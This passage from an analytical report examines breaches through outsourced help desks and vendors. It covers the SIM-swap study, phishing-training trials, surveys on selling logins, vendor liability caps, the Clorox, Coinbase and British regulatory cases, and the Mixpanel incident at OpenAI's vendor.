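The number of organisations that lost data through products and services they shared with others probably rose, but by less than the jump from 30% to 48% suggests. The series contains no good evidence that outsourced workers became easier to deceive or bribe.

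### What a risk per vendor or worker would require

A company deciding whether to hire a vendor needs to know how likely that vendor is to cause a breach. It cannot work this out from the share of past breaches that began with third parties, even if every breach was classified correctly.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, each gives logins to 50 vendors, making 50,000 connections. In one year the companies suffer 100 breaches, 48 of them through vendors. The third-party share of breaches is 48%, but a company's chance of a breach through a vendor that year is 4.8%, and the chance for any one connection is about 0.1%.

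The next year, each company doubles its vendors to 100, and the risk per connection stays the same. Breaches through vendors rise to 96 and other breaches stay at 52, so the third-party share rises to 65%. Each company's total risk from vendors has doubled, even though the average vendor is no more dangerous than before.

The third-party share could also reach 65% because the companies became safer. Suppose they keep their original 50 vendors but improve their own defences, and the other breaches fall from 52 to 26. The vendors still account for 48 breaches, now out of 74, so the third-party share rises by 17 points to 65% even though the vendors are no worse.

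Comparing outsourced workers with employees raises a similar difficulty, because each group's share of breaches can't be interpreted without knowing the group's size. Suppose the industry has 100,000 support agents, and 100 breaches begin with a support agent, 30 of them with an outsourced one. If 20,000 agents are outsourced, there are 1.5 breaches per 1,000 outsourced agents and about 0.9 per 1,000 in-house agents, so the outsourced agents are riskier. If 40,000 are outsourced, the rates are about 0.8 and 1.2, and the in-house agents are riskier.

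A fair comparison would also have to match contractors with employees who do similar work. An outsourced help desk agent who resets passwords can do more harm than an employee who books meeting rooms. Researchers would need to know how many accounts each group held, how long each account was open, and what it could access. They would also need both groups to be monitored equally well, because a client that watches its contractors more closely will catch more of them.

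Clients already have much of this information, since their login systems list every account. But breaches are too rare for one client to learn much from its own records. At the invented rate of 1.5 breaches per 1,000 agents a year, a client with 200 outsourced agents would expect one about every three years. Many clients would have to pool their records, including records of breaches they never made public.

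Insurers are better placed to estimate the risk per company because they know how many policyholders made no claim in a year. Some already contribute to the DBIR. To calculate the risk per vendor, they would also need to know which vendors each policyholder used and what access each vendor had.

Some rates per worker exist, but they measure other things. NetClean, whose software looks for illegal or extreme material on work computers, supplied the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* with data from almost 270,000 machines. About 1 in 500 employees had opened material that could expose them to blackmail. This rate measures how many people someone might be able to coerce, not how many gave up any data.

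Even a good rate of breaches per worker would combine how often attackers try with how often they succeed. Breach statistics leave out failed attempts. Amazon, for example, said in 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 attempts by North Koreans to join as remote workers. Suppose attackers make 1,000 calls to outsourced help desks and fool the agent in 2% of them, and make 100 calls to in-house desks and fool the agent in 5%. The outsourced desks would have 20 breaches and the in-house desks 5, even though the outsourced agents were fooled less often per call.

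## Experiments and surveys on deceiving or buying support staff

Breach statistics leave out the attempts that support staff refuse, but researchers can count these refusals by phoning support lines themselves. The test most similar to a help-desk attack took place at phone companies.

### Fifty calls to phone carriers

Like a help desk agent, an agent who handles SIM swaps has to decide whether an unseen caller owns the account they are asking to control. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) found that about four in five SIM swap attempts at American carriers succeeded.

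The researchers, all at Princeton, opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five carriers and used them for at least a week. Between May and July 2019 their assistants phoned the carriers, said their SIM card seemed faulty, and asked to move the number to a new card. The assistants pretended to know only the customer's name and phone number. If they could not answer a question, they claimed to have forgotten or gave a wrong answer. They did not fake their caller ID or ask for a manager.

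| Carrier | Successes in 10 calls | What got the caller through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No completed check (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | No completed check (3) |

In 30 of the 39 successes, the agent asked a question that the caller answered correctly, but an outsider could create the answer beforehand. Anyone could buy a refill card in a shop, add credit to a stranger's account, and so know the date and amount of the last payment. An attacker could also trick the customer into ringing a particular number, then name it as a recent call. Callers who had failed other questions, such as the account's PIN, needed only one correct answer to pass.

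The other nine successes look more like the Clorox calls. Agents at Tracfone and US Mobile moved the number even though the caller had not passed any check, and the carriers' software allowed it. Some agents also gave hints. One at AT&T told the caller whether his guesses at a date were getting closer.

At the three largest carriers, an agent who followed the rules would still have transferred the number to the caller. Better training could have prevented at most the nine swaps made without a check, and software that blocked a swap until the caller passed one would have prevented them more reliably. Lee and colleagues recommended both measures and dropping the weak questions.

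With only ten calls per carrier, ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, and the difference between Tracfone's six successes and US Mobile's three could easily be chance. The researchers described their results as a lower bound because real attackers often know more about the victim. This is convincing for Tracfone and US Mobile, which accepted personal details, such as street addresses, that the assistants did not use. It is less convincing for T-Mobile and Verizon, where nearly all the successes depended on recent calls. The same assistant played both attacker and victim, so the study did not test whether real customers could be tricked into making those calls. However, agents sometimes accepted incoming calls as proof, and an attacker can create those by ringing the victim.

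In 2021 the acting head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, cited the study as showing that four in five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed. The study cannot support a national rate, because it gave equal weight to five carriers of very different sizes and mainly tested prepaid accounts, which made up only 21% of American connections. The researchers also tried one ordinary monthly account at each of three carriers and found tentative signs of stronger checks.

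T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers, which would have blocked the method behind all ten of its failures. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules requiring carriers to improve their checks. Lee and colleagues say the FCC cited their work more than 50 times. The 2019 success rates are therefore a poor guide to what the same carriers would do now.

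### The training trial at UC San Diego Health

When staff are deceived, companies usually respond with more training. The strongest evidence on whether this works is a randomised trial of 19,789 full-time employees at a large Californian healthcare organisation, which Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. For eight months in 2023, the organisation's security team sent each employee one fake phishing email a month.

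The trial randomly assigned employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw training material. It was either a page to read or a set of questions, and its content was either general or about the email they had just received.

Averaged over all the emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Training made little difference on the holiday email, with click rates of 31.0% in the control group and 29.9% to 32.0% in the trained groups. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

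One reason for the small effect is that people ignored the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later. They may have been more careful people already. But employees who finished the reading-only version showed no such improvement, which is some evidence that the interactive questions taught people something. The mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference. Employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

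Earlier studies had reported larger benefits, but many used volunteers in a laboratory or tracked an organisation's click rate over time without an untrained comparison group. Without such a group, training appears to work whenever the later emails happen to be less tempting. In trials with a control group, Caputo and colleagues found no significant effect, and Lain and colleagues, who studied 14,000 corporate employees for 15 months, found that trained staff did worse.

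Training may still work for help desks. The trial measured whether busy people click on a link, and only those who clicked received training. A help desk agent does the same identity check many times a day, and a supervisor can rehearse it with the whole team. That check ought to be easier to teach than general suspicion of email, but training for it needs its own trial, with fake phone calls as the test.

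### Simulated calls and artificial voices

Few companies test their staff by phone. In the simulations Verizon collected for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the median click rate was 40% higher for calls and text messages than for email. Ucar, in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives the rates as 1.4% for email and about 2% for phone-based approaches. He runs Keepnet, which sells phone simulations and contributed data to Verizon. He concludes that a typical employee is roughly 40% more likely to fall for a scam call than a scam email, "all else equal".

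Most other conditions probably differed too. The phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns and combines calls with texts. The gap is 0.6 percentage points, whereas the emails at UC San Diego Health differed from one another by up to 29 points, so slightly more convincing stories in the phone campaigns would be enough to explain the gap.

The 2% rate also does not show how often help desks refuse impostors, because most employees can ignore a strange message, while a help desk agent has to answer the phone and is there to solve the caller's problem. Lee's assistants succeeded in 78% of their calls. Verizon's analysts write that training support staff to resist manipulation "is not as simple as 'check if the email is external'".

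Artificial voices could make deceptive calls to support staff cheaper and more convincing. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time and mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Voice software has improved since, so listeners would probably do worse today.

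But recognising a voice is a different task from refusing a request. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a more recent listening test, was designed to play only the opening of each scam call, with no request for money or data, so it cannot show how many listeners would have gone on to reset a password.

Voice cloning also matters less to a help desk than the 80% figure suggests. An agent at a large company has never heard most of the employees speak, so a caller needs only a plausible voice, as was apparently true of the Clorox caller. Cloning is more dangerous when the listener knows the person, as when an assistant takes a call from her manager. For help desks, the larger change may be the number of calls, since software can call many desks at once in whatever language or accent the attacker chooses.

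Email is a partial precedent. According to Mimecast, an email security company, Verizon reported that the amount of AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled without a measurable rise in the success rate. But at a constant success rate, doubling the number of attempts would still double the number of victims.

### What workers say about selling a login

Researchers cannot offer real bribes, so they ask workers about selling access. In July 2025 the research agency Opinion Matters surveyed 2,000 British employees of companies with at least 1,000 staff. Cifas, a not-for-profit fraud prevention body that also sells training and other services against insider fraud, sponsored the survey. Cifas' *A fifth of UK employees admit to ‘moonlighting’ for a competitor* (2025) states that 13% "admit to sharing company login details for money".

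Cifas' *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026) overstates its finding in the title. The 13% includes both workers who had sold their login to a former colleague in the past year and workers who knew someone who had. Cifas' *What Happens When Fraud Tempts UK Workers?* gives the figure as "An eighth (18%)", presumably a typing error, because an eighth is 12.5%.

Because the question includes the words "or know someone", the share of employees who have sold a login could be much smaller than the share who said yes. Suppose each employee would hear about a sale by any of 20 colleagues. If 0.7% of employees had sold a login, about 13% would have sold one or know someone who had. If each employee would hear about sales by only five colleagues, about 2.3% would need to be sellers to reach the same 13%. Sellers presumably keep quiet, which would make the true share higher,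 but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

The scenario was also mild, because the seller believes he is giving harmless, one-time access. It is one of five situations Cifas put to employees, and Heaton lists all five in *Insider fraud is mostly the people you already hired*. Someone who would lend a former teammate a login for £50 might still refuse a stranger on Telegram who wanted customers' bank details.

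Another 13% of respondents called selling access justifiable, while 75% called it completely unjustified. Approval rose with seniority, from 32% of senior managers to 43% of top executives and 81% of business owners. Cifas treats the figures as a warning about workplace culture, but the 81% more likely reflects a problem with the survey. A sample of people employed by large companies can include only a few owners, and an owner has little reason to approve of staff selling access to the business. Some of these respondents may have misread the question or answered without reading it, and such answers would also inflate the 13%.

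Even a perfectly worded survey would be a poor guide to who takes a bribe. An employee filling in a form faces no recruiter, particular sum or risk of dismissal, so she can say yes without consequences. The agents who sold Coinbase's records, by contrast, had a real offer. Someone who sincerely says no may also answer differently a year later, when she is in debt and a colleague is already being paid. The respondents in Britain worked directly for large companies, so their answers are weak evidence about contract agents in India or the Philippines.

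Survey researchers can reduce one of these problems, the fear of confessing, by adding a coin flip. Asked whether they have ever sold a login, respondents each flip a coin in secret, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. No single "yes" is incriminating, but researchers can still estimate from the total how many people have sold one. If 53% answer "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 3 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 6% have sold a login. The method does not correct for careless respondents, and it measures past sales, not how people would respond to an offer.

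### A fair test of outsourced and in-house staff

None of these studies compares outsourced with in-house staff. Lee and colleagues do not report who employed the carriers' agents. The trial at UC San Diego Health covered only full-time employees, and Cifas did not separate contract staff from others in its published results.

A direct comparison would use companies that have both an in-house and an outsourced help desk handling the same kind of reset under the same written procedure. Trained callers would phone both desks with the same stories, in random order and at matching times of day, without knowing which desk they had reached. They would try to take over dummy accounts, as the Princeton team did, so that no real employee lost access. The researchers would record whether the agent reset the login and whether the agent followed the procedure, because a reset granted after the caller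 correctly answers the required questions shows a flaw in the procedure.

If callers deceived in-house support desks in 10% of calls and outsourced desks in 15%, researchers would need about 700 calls to each kind of desk to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would have to spread those calls over many companies, for example 35 to each desk at 20 companies, because 700 calls to a single vendor would mostly measure that vendor. They would also need to space the calls over months, because agents who catch one impostor will warn their colleagues.

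Companies may still choose to outsource the desks that were already the weakest or busiest. A company about to outsource its help desk could avoid this problem by moving randomly chosen departments first and testing both desks during the changeover. Any difference would then be due to the move, not the kind of department. Managers should promise, as those at UC San Diego Health did, that the results will not affect anyone's job. Otherwise, agents may refuse genuine callers during the test.

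Researchers could first test the calls on volunteers. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), participants played company staff and took calls without knowing that the callers were AI programs. Each new group received more warnings about giving out sensitive data. The same set-up could compare different scripts and checks cheaply, but it could not replace calls to real support desks, because people playing a role with invented data have no call targets to meet and no employer to fear.

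To test responses to bribery, a company could send both groups a message from a fake recruiter and count how many agents report it. An agent who doesn't report it has not agreed to anything and may only have deleted it as spam. But if one group reported the message much less often, the client would know that a real offer was more likely to go unnoticed there.

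## Who paid after outsourced breaches

Who will pay for a breach partly determines how carefully a vendor trains its agents and how tightly a client limits their access. In the best-known American cases, the client paid most of the costs and is not known to have recovered much from the vendor. British regulators have recently fined service providers directly, and a California court is hearing a claim that an outsourcing firm should cover all of its client's losses.

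### How the bill reaches each company

Suppose an impostor tricks Rosa, the support agent at Calder, into giving up her login and copies Fenwick's customer records. Fenwick pays first, for investigators, lawyers and notices to customers, and it also loses sales. A regulator may fine it for weak security, and customers may sue it for failing to protect their data. If Fenwick is publicly listed, shareholders may sue too, claiming that it misled them about its security.

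Fenwick can then try to recover its losses from Calder under their contract. Such contracts often contain an indemnity, a promise to cover some of the other party's losses. They usually also contain a liability cap, the most that one party can recover from the other, commonly set at a year or two of fees. Another clause typically rules out indirect losses, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2013). That clause often covers lost sales, which can be the largest part of the damage.

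Insurance covers some of the remaining costs. Target's insurers paid about $90 million of its $292 million in breach costs, and Marks & Spencer received £100 million from its insurers after an attack that it had estimated would reduce profit by £300 million. Vendors also buy insurance, but Cognizant warns in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, that it keeps "a significant portion of risk" through its deductibles. A vendor can also lose the client, as Sitel lost Okta.

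European and British data protection law divides these responsibilities more explicitly. A data controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a data processor handles it on the controller's behalf. Fenwick would be the controller of its customers' records and Calder the processor. Both must keep the data secure, and regulators can fine either. The controller must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, and the processor must report a breach to the controller without undue delay. If both are at fault, an injured customer can claim the whole loss from either, which can then recover a share from the other. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so more depends on the contract.

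### Target, Capital One and Okta

Banks received the largest known settlements from Target because they had replaced customers' cards and refunded fraudulent purchases. In 2015 Target agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that issued Visa cards and about $39 million to other banks and credit unions, mainly over MasterCard cards. Target also set up a $10 million fund for consumers. In 2017 it paid $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia.

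Fazio Mechanical Services, whose login the thieves had used, is not known to have paid anything towards these settlements. As a regional refrigeration contractor, it could not have covered much of the $292 million. Two banks sued Trustwave, a security company that they said had assessed Target's defences, but dropped the case within days.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for not properly assessing the risks before it moved its systems to the cloud. American bank regulators hold banks responsible for work they outsource, so Capital One remained responsible after it hired Amazon.

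Customers sued Amazon along with Capital One, and the judge allowed negligence claims against both to proceed. Capital One agreed to fund the $190 million settlement, which also ended the claims against Amazon. The settlement came to just under $2 for each of the roughly 100 million Americans affected. Capital One had said in 2019 that it carried up to $400 million of cyber insurance with a $10 million deductible, so its insurers may have paid much of the settlement.

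Okta agreed in 2024 to pay $60 million to settle its shareholders' lawsuit. The suit also accused Okta of misleading investors about its difficulties in absorbing Auth0, a company it had bought, so the Sitel breach accounts for at most part of that sum. There is no public sign that Sitel contributed to the settlement.

Vendors may have paid more than these cases suggest, through confidential settlements or discounts on later work. But listed vendors have to tell investors about large losses. Cognizant reported in 2026 that it had never made material payments under its indemnities, and TaskUs (2026) reported no significant losses under its own. Cognizant takes in more than $5 billion a quarter, so it could pay a client tens of millions without the payment counting as material. TaskUs is much smaller, so its statement is better evidence that Coinbase had not recovered much of its $307 million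 by the middle of 2026.

### What a liability cap leaves out

A client can usually recover more than the liability cap only if an exception in the contract applies. In *Technology and Outsourcing 2025*, Harvey, Parks and colleagues (2025) list gross negligence, wilful misconduct and breaches of confidentiality among the typical exceptions in American outsourcing contracts. They add that many states do not let a company disclaim liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

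California's Supreme Court applied a similar rule in a dispute over barbecue sauce. Contractual limits on damages cannot protect a company from liability for wilful harm, according to Clark Hill's *California Supreme Court Holds That Limitations of Liability Provisions Are Unenforceable*. In that case, a food company had hired a manufacturer under a contract that limited damages and barred the manufacturer from reverse-engineering the recipe.

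Gross negligence is harder to identify than wilful harm. Large outsourcing contracts often adopt New York law, under which courts look for reckless indifference or conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing". California courts look for a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. Mayer Brown warned that the standard is difficult to meet and that the outcome depends heavily on the facts of each case. An agent who forgets to ask one question on a busy night is probably only negligent, but a vendor that knows its agents never ask it may be grossly negligent.

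English contracts also set out liabilities that the cap does not limit, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Liability 101*. The wording of the cap can change a supplier's maximum liability by millions of pounds. Bird & Bird's *Interesting English judgement on the interpretation of limitation of liability clause* describes a dispute over a cancelled IT project. The energy supplier Drax argued that a separate cap applied to each type of claim, for a total of about £31 million, while its IT supplier, Wipro, argued for a single cap of about £11.5 million. The court agreed with Wipro.

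### Clorox v. Cognizant

Clorox is trying to avoid a cap of this kind. CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures* lists its four claims against Cognizant: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, gross negligence, and intentional misrepresentation. To prove the last claim, Clorox must show that Cognizant said it had trained its agents when it knew it had not.

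The companies' 2013 agreement capped damages and waived consequential damages, according to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Hunton. But it exempted gross negligence and certain data obligations. Clorox puts its direct clean-up costs at $49 million, and whether it can recover most of the other $331 million it is claiming may depend on those exemptions. Without them, the waiver would probably rule out damages for much of the lost business, and the cap would limit any remaining damages.

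Cognizant's claim that it provided only narrow help desk services therefore matters legally. If resetting a login is a routine clerical task, doing it badly looks like an ordinary breach of contract, to which the cap applies. Skipping the identity check looks much more serious if the reset is part of the client's security.

In March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's intentional misrepresentation claim against Cognizant but let most of the lawsuit continue, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. Hunton says the court regarded the handling of credentials and second login factors as a critical security function rather than low-level administrative work, and found the alleged failures serious enough to support a claim of gross negligence.

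That is a significant loss for Cognizant, but the court has not found that Cognizant was grossly negligent. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so Clorox still has to prove them. Clorox has lost the claim that most directly alleged deliberate wrongdoing, the conduct a liability cap is least likely to cover. The message about training may still help Clorox, because a vendor that said its agents had been trained without checking whether they had would look careless even if nobody lied.

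Clorox's best argument is that the check was easy and that agents apparently skipped it on several calls. One failure could be a single agent's lapse, but repeated failures suggest that the desk did not follow the procedure at all. The complaint also indicates that the companies had an established way to pass new procedures from Clorox to Cognizant, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing*. If so, Cognizant will find it hard to argue that the new check was outside its duties.

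Cognizant's report to investors for the quarter that ended days after the ruling does not list the Clorox suit among the cases that could seriously harm its financial position. The $380 million claim is about 45% of Cognizant's operating income for that quarter. Cognizant may expect to win, settle for much less or have insurers pay, or it may be large enough to absorb the loss. Hunton thinks Clorox's stronger bargaining position could influence a settlement more than any final decision about the cap. No trial or settlement seems to have been reported.

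### Why some Coinbase customers sue TaskUs

Coinbase's user agreement contains an arbitration clause, which sends customers' disputes with the company to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Customers would generally have to bring their claims one at a time, and many would not bother over a small loss. They had no such agreement with TaskUs.

The first suit against TaskUs alone came on May 27, 2025, when Coinbase already faced at least 13 proposed class actions, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase's Customer Service Provider Sued Over Data Breach* (2025). Its claims included negligence and violations of California's consumer and privacy laws. In August the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2025), which groups similar federal lawsuits for pretrial work, assigned the Coinbase cases to Judge Edgardo Ramos in New York. TaskUs opposed having its case included, and the panel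 left that decision to the New York court.

The customers' lawyers disagreed about whether to sue Coinbase along with TaskUs. One group wanted a single complaint against both companies, with 15 law firms cooperating. Greenbaum Olbrantz, which had filed the first suit against TaskUs, argued that naming Coinbase would almost guarantee a request for arbitration, Blockworks reported. If the court granted Coinbase's request, each customer would have to arbitrate separately. If the court refused, Coinbase could appeal, and the whole case might have to wait. Coinbase had won a 2023 Supreme Court decision that requires federal trial courts to pause a case during such an appeal.

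The other lawyers said they knew how to deal with arbitration clauses, and for a time their approach seemed likely to succeed. In September 2025 a judge said TaskUs would be a "major participant" in the combined litigation, Brush (2025) reported in *Coinbase Vendor Called 'Major' Cog In 'Insider Bribery' MDL*. An amended complaint added TaskUs as a defendant in October. But the complaint that replaced it on January 15, 2026 left TaskUs out, according to TaskUs' *Commitments and Contingencies*, so Coinbase and TaskUs now face separate cases.

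Coinbase was still preparing its arbitration request in February 2026, when the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2026) moved another customer's suit to New York. The customer alleged that thieves had used his data to steal about $400,000 in cryptocurrency and Coinbase had failed to help when he reported it. He opposed the transfer, arguing that the other plaintiffs had not lost money as he had. The panel replied that the cases shared the same basic facts and that one court could interpret the arbitration clause consistently. No decision on the clause seems to have been reported.

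The case against TaskUs has advanced further. On July 28, 2026, the court dismissed some of the claims at TaskUs's request and let the others proceed. TaskUs's report to investors does not identify the surviving claims. The plaintiffs can now presumably demand documents that might show how many agents took part, but they have not yet proved anything or won any money.

Another advantage of suing the vendor is that the liability cap in the contract between Coinbase and TaskUs should not bind customers, who never signed it. But under the economic loss doctrine, many American courts refuse to compensate purely financial harm through a negligence claim. *HR Software Loophole* (2026), a legal paper on personnel software vendors, concludes that such claims rarely overcome the doctrine.

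A vendor may be able to use arbitration too. Kroll, which handled bankruptcy claims for the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, suffered a data breach in 2023. A Texas magistrate judge recommended letting it arbitrate claims by FTX's customers, according to Law360's *Kroll Can Arbitrate Some Data Claims, Ax Others, Judge Says*. Whether Greenbaum Olbrantz's strategy avoids arbitration therefore depends on the particular agreements.

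Vendors sometimes pay the people whose data they lose. Law360's *Conduent Inks $80M Breach Deal With 62M Class Members* reports that the service provider Conduent agreed to an $80 million settlement, subject to a judge's approval. That is about $1.29 a person before legal fees, less than in the Capital One settlement. People suing the software vendor Accellion have done worse so far. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that a judge limited their class action to nominal damages, a token sum, and refused to lift that limit when they brought in a new expert.

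In 2025, TaskUs and Shopify settled the 2022 suit over the breach of Ledger's customer data for an undisclosed amount, according to Blockworks. In July 2026, six years after the breach, another Ledger customer sued TaskUs, Shopify and Ledger in Texas for more than $3 million.

### When British regulators fine the vendor

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has fined clients for breaches that began with a vendor. In 2020 it fined British Airways £20 million after an attacker got into the airline's network with the login of a worker at Swissport, its cargo handler. The airline had not required a second login factor on that account and had missed other chances to limit the attack. The regulator also fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million that year, after attackers tampered with another company's chatbot on Ticketmaster's payment page.

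In March 2025 the regulator fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million over the 2022 ransomware attack that disrupted the health service's phone line. It was the regulator's first fine against a data processor under the current law. The intruders had used a customer account without a second login factor. They took data on 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people who received care at home. The regulator had first proposed a fine of about £6 million, and Advanced agreed not to appeal the lower figure.

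The regulator fined Capita, which runs pension schemes and other services for many organisations, £14 million that October, after attackers stole the data of 6.6 million people in 2023. Capita's security software raised an alert within ten minutes of the first intrusion, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the affected computer, against a target of one hour. The parent company was fined £8 million as a controller, and its pensions subsidiary £6 million as a processor for the schemes. The regulator had first proposed a total of £45 million.

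Whether the client or the vendor was fined depended fairly consistently on which of them controlled the system involved. British Airways controlled the remote login that the attacker used. Advanced and Capita ran the systems that failed, and a hospital or pension scheme could not have isolated Capita's computer itself. The amounts are hard to predict. Advanced paid almost £39 per person affected and Capita about £2. The sensitivity of the health data may explain some of that gap, and fines do not rise in proportion to the number of victims.

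### Investors and lost business

Michel Benaroch's *Third-Party Induced Cyber Incidents* (2021) compared how investors treated clients and vendors. He studied 1,397 incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, of which 246 involved a third party. For each one, he compared the company's share price after the news with the price expected from its usual relation to the market.

Clients' share prices fell about as much after a vendor's failure as after their own, so investors did not seem to excuse a company when its vendor was at fault. Small vendors' share prices fell significantly more. Large vendors' share prices showed no detectable fall, perhaps because one incident was minor compared with their whole business, or because investors expected clients to stay.

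The study can't cover companies without a share price, which include many vendors, such as Fazio and Sitel. It also measures investors' expectations in the days after the news, before anyone knew how the lawsuits would end. Okta, which was both Sitel's client and a vendor to other companies, lost about 11% of its market value the day after the screenshots became widely known. The Sitel breach seems to have cost Okta much less in the end, judging by its later finding that the intruder had opened two customers' accounts.

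Recent financial results from two large outsourcing firms are consistent with Benaroch's finding about large vendors. TaskUs's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 5% higher than a year earlier, and revenue from services delivered in India rose 2% despite the layoffs in Indore. Its AI services grew by about a quarter. Cognizant's revenue rose almost 6% in the first quarter. Both might have grown faster without the breaches, but neither seems to have lost many clients over them.

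### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and others don't have to spend money on less efficient ones. The principle is harder to apply to most of these breaches because two parties could each have prevented them cheaply.

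At Clorox, the vendor was clearly one of the parties that could have prevented the breach cheaply. A help desk agent can ask for a manager's name in a few seconds, and only the vendor hears every call. But Clorox could have limited what an ordinary employee's login opened, so it could probably have prevented some of the later damage at lower cost than the vendor. At Target, the client seems to have been mainly the one better placed to prevent the damage. Fazio, the vendor, could have bought a better malware scanner, but it had no way to separate Target's tills from the rest of the network.

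TaskUs was best placed to keep phones off its agents' desks, and Coinbase could limit how many records each agent opened. Capital One could have corrected its firewall at little cost. Amazon could have protected thousands of customers by changing one product, which might have been cheaper overall than relying on each customer to avoid the same mistake.

A liability cap weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent breaches. Suppose Fenwick would lose $100 million in a breach through Calder's help desk, and there is a 1% chance of one each year. Calder could halve that chance by calling employees back on a known number, at a cost of $100,000 a year. This would prevent an average of $500,000 in losses a year. But if Calder's liability is capped at $2 million, calling back saves Calder only $10,000 a year on average, so it won't do it unless Fenwick pays.

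Fenwick should be willing to pay, since it would save about $490,000 a year. A cap therefore does little harm if the client knows which precaution it wants and can check that the vendor takes it, but it does more harm if the client has to trust a message that the team has been educated.

Without the cap, Calder would have to cover every dollar, and Fenwick would have less reason to limit what its help desk accounts can access, even if doing so would prevent most of the damage. Calder would also raise its price to cover the risk or refuse the work. Keeping the cap with an exception for gross negligence is a reasonable compromise. The vendor pays in full when it neglects an obvious and inexpensive check, and the client bears most of the cost of ordinary mistakes, which it should expect and design its systems to survive.

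The compromise is still crude. If Cognizant's agents were grossly negligent but poor separation inside Clorox's network caused half the loss, making Cognizant pay all $380 million would give Clorox too little reason to improve. American courts can often divide damages by fault in a negligence claim, but they generally do not for breach of contract. The two companies could agree on a division in advance by setting a separate, higher liability cap for security failures and listing the precautions each must take.

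Even a well-designed liability rule will not deter a vendor that cannot pay damages. Fazio had little to lose beyond the value of its business. TaskUs can pay more, but in March 2026 it borrowed $500 million and put part of it towards a special dividend of $332.8 million, slightly more than Coinbase's recorded expense for the theft. Nothing suggests that TaskUs did this to avoid claims, but a successful plaintiff would find it harder to collect money that has gone to shareholders. A client can require a vendor to carry enough insurance, and an insurer that expects to pay claims has its own reason to inspect the vendor's help desk.

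*HR Software Loophole* proposes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce liability limits because of gross negligence or public policy. For outsourced support, the case for this is weakest when the client is a company like Clorox or Coinbase, which has lawyers to negotiate exceptions and staff to test the vendor. It is stronger for a dentist's office that must accept a provider's standard terms. Customers whose records an agent sells are in the worst position, because they had no say in the contract and usually could not have known which vendor was answering the phone.

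## Incidents at AI developers' vendors in 2025 and 2026

The claims against Cognizant and TaskUs are mostly about lost sales, stolen cryptocurrency and exposed personal records. An AI developer's vendors may also hold details of how it trains its models, or have access to models that the public cannot use. Between November 2025 and November 2026, outsiders reportedly obtained both, along with customer lists and the text customers had sent to models. No developer is known to have lost its model weights in these incidents.

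### Mixpanel, November 2025

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where software developers manage their OpenAI accounts. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data stolen from Mixpanel may have included these users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers.

*Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026) reconstructs the events from statements by Mixpanel and OpenAI. On November 8 Mixpanel detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages, and on November 9 it learned that an attacker had exported a dataset from its systems. It replaced compromised credentials and reset every employee's password, so the messages had probably given the attacker a working login. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected data until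 November 25. OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

OpenAI said the attacker did not enter its own systems or obtain chats, passwords, keys or payment details. Mixpanel, a web analytics firm, had no use for model weights, and nothing suggests that it had access to any. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began reviewing its other vendors' security, and warned customers to expect fraudulent emails.

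Chen and Anwar use the case to develop a concept they call transitive trust. A customer trusts OpenAI, OpenAI relies on Mixpanel, and Mixpanel relies on its employees, so the customer ends up depending on how a stranger answers a text message. From this they derive four propositions:

- Each vendor that handles a company's customer data adds to what the company has to answer for.
- The risk from stolen data depends on what an attacker can do with it, whatever category the contract puts it in.
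- Certificates and annual audits become less reliable as conditions at the vendor change.
- The more vendors hold customers' data, the more work a breach creates for the company the customers deal with.

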